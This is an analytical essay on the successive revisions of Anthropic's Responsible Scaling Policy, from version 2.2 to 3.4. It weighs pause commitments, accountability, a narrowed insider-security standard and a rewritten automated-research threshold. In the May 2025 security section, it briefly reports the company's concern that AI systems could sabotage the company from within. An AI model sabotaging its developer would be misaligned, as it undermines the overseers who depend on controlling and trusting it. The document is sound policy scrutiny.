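Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same point to *TIME*, saying the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

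Anthropic adds in its announcement that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuades few people. It also found that the political climate had turned against regulation.

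The company's third argument is that some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which judged that "SL5", a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". But for its two most demanding thresholds, Anthropic itself recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level down. SL4 may also be out of reach on the timescale Anthropic has in mind, though the RAND quotation doesn't establish that.

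Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, gave a reason for the revision from inside the company. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

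I find this the most persuasive of the arguments for the change.

A company that must halt its business if a test comes out badly has a strong incentive to find fault with the test. Removing that requirement makes it easier to answer honestly whether a model is dangerous, but it also removes most of the answer's purpose, since Anthropic no longer has to stop if the answer is yes.

Anthropic could instead have left version 2.2 in force and invoked the footnote on competitors when it needed to. It would then have acknowledged publicly, on a known date, that it was lowering its safeguards because a rival had gone ahead. Anthropic's point about ambiguous evidence partly answers this, because the announcement might have alarmed nobody. But outsiders would at least have known when the exception began.

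### The critics' case

Critics reply that a promise gives no assurance if the company can drop it once it becomes a burden. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund a company whose safety rules cut into returns, so even a developer that began with good intentions would face pressure to put profit first.

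The prediction was right about the direction, but "no assurance" goes too far. Anthropic credits the old policy with prompting the company to build classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The promise seems to have worked while it was easy to keep, but it gave no assurance about the cases where it would be hard to keep, which mattered most.

Anthropic also changed the policy before any model had forced it to pause. It writes that the situation it fears, in which it stops and less careful rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule early is more honest than waiting until it applies, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause.

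Gallagher and Anthropic disagree less about what went wrong with the RSP than their tone suggests. Gallagher thinks its requirements were sound and that it failed because no other company had to meet them, which is nearly Anthropic's explanation. They disagree about the remedy, which Gallagher thinks should be an independent body that writes the standards under government oversight. Anthropic also says that third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers, but in the meantime it asks readers to accept public goals and reports.

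GovAI narrowly sides with Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index later criticized the retreat for a similar reason.

### Learning and accountability

Much of the disagreement comes from differing views of what a framework is for. SaferAI distinguishes between using a framework to help a company learn internally and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account.

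There is a good case for version 3.0 as a tool for learning. Staff can plan better around a goal they can reach than around a standard nobody knows how to meet. Anthropic says that writing a report on its safeguards in May 2025 improved its understanding of the risks, and the Risk Reports make that a regular exercise. If the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's assessments as Karnofsky describes, removing them should also help.

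The revision does much worse on accountability. Under version 2.2, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. The check was imperfect because Anthropic itself judged whether a model had passed the threshold, but the question had a yes-or-no answer. Under version 3.0, an outsider can easily check whether a report appeared on time, but whether the report justifies going ahead is a matter of opinion, and a weak justification has no set consequence outside the competitor scenarios.

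Zhu's 93% figure bears on accountability. It can't show whether Anthropic now manages risk better or worse.

### The security change of May 2025

The timing of an earlier revision is part of the dispute. Anthropic put version 2.2 into effect on May 14, 2025 and described it as "a minor revision" to a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard must guard against. The standard previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

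Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The word therefore describes an employee's permissions rather than their skill, and the exclusion covers the people best placed to steal a model.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He also noted that outsiders didn't know how many employees had the kind of access the footnote describes.

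Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, which version 3.0 reproduces. The biological threat it was concerned about involves many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats all the safeguards) was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

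The argument about biological weapons has a gap. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give many people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent. The company may be right that this is unlikely.

The dates fit Greenblatt's explanation, but they also fit a more innocent one, that staff noticed the standard's scope was unclear or excessive when they were about to apply it for the first time. An internal assessment from early May of whether Anthropic already met the old wording could help decide between the two explanations. A tracker without access to such an assessment should record the narrowing, the two dates and the stated reason. Zhu's count of weakenings leaves out the redlined revisions, including this one.

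### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months. It presented version 3.1, in April, as a clarification, stating among other things that it remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. This is reassuring about its attitude, but a promise to "consider" pausing creates little obligation.

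The table lists the main changes in the three later versions, with the direction that Zhu's rules would suggest.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | April 29 | The Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Strengthened |
| 3.3 | May 26 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Weakened |
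| 3.4 | July 8 | Public Risk Reports show where Anthropic has redacted material | Strengthened |
| 3.4 | July 8 | New threshold for automated research | Mixed |

The change to the weapons threshold is mixed because the required level of damage fell while the required level of model capability rose. In version 3.0, a model had to give significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 to meet the threshold. In version 3.4, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists from design to release.

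The change to internal sharing matters because employees are a check on redactions. Anthropic said in version 3.0 that many staff would see the full report and could object if the public version hid too much. The two hundred people who now receive the full report are still a large group, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted copy.

### The threshold for automated research

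Anthropic has rewritten one threshold repeatedly. It concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could make every other risk arrive sooner.

- **Version 2.2:** Anthropic would have "observed or projected" two years' worth of progress in one year, measured by the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model. It estimated average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth was roughly 1,000-fold.
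- **Version 3.0:** A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic no longer gave a figure.
- **Version 3.1:** Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and not doubling researchers' productivity.
- **Version 3.4:** Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

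The July wording makes the threshold easier to reach in some ways and harder in others. It adds the replacement of staff as an explicit way to meet the threshold, and the word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast, much as "projected" did in version 2.2. But progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. This baseline depends partly on Anthropic's judgment of what would have happened without that help, whereas the old one was a fixed historical period that outsiders could estimate for themselves.

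On November 10, 2026, four months after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The finding therefore relied on the word "expect" in "observe or expect".

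The consequences are lighter than under version 2.2, where the corresponding threshold required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. Because the wording has changed so much, the November statement doesn't show that Anthropic would have met the old threshold. Under version 3.4, the main binding consequences are the external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and the promises that depend on competitors.

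Even those may not follow automatically. Both apply to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic calls a model highly capable if "it crosses the threshold" for automated research. But the company can now meet that threshold because of the pace of progress it expects, even if no existing model has crossed it. The policy doesn't settle whether a current model then counts as highly capable. Anthropic published its last Risk Report on August 14, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. How that report handles external review should show how the company interprets the rule.
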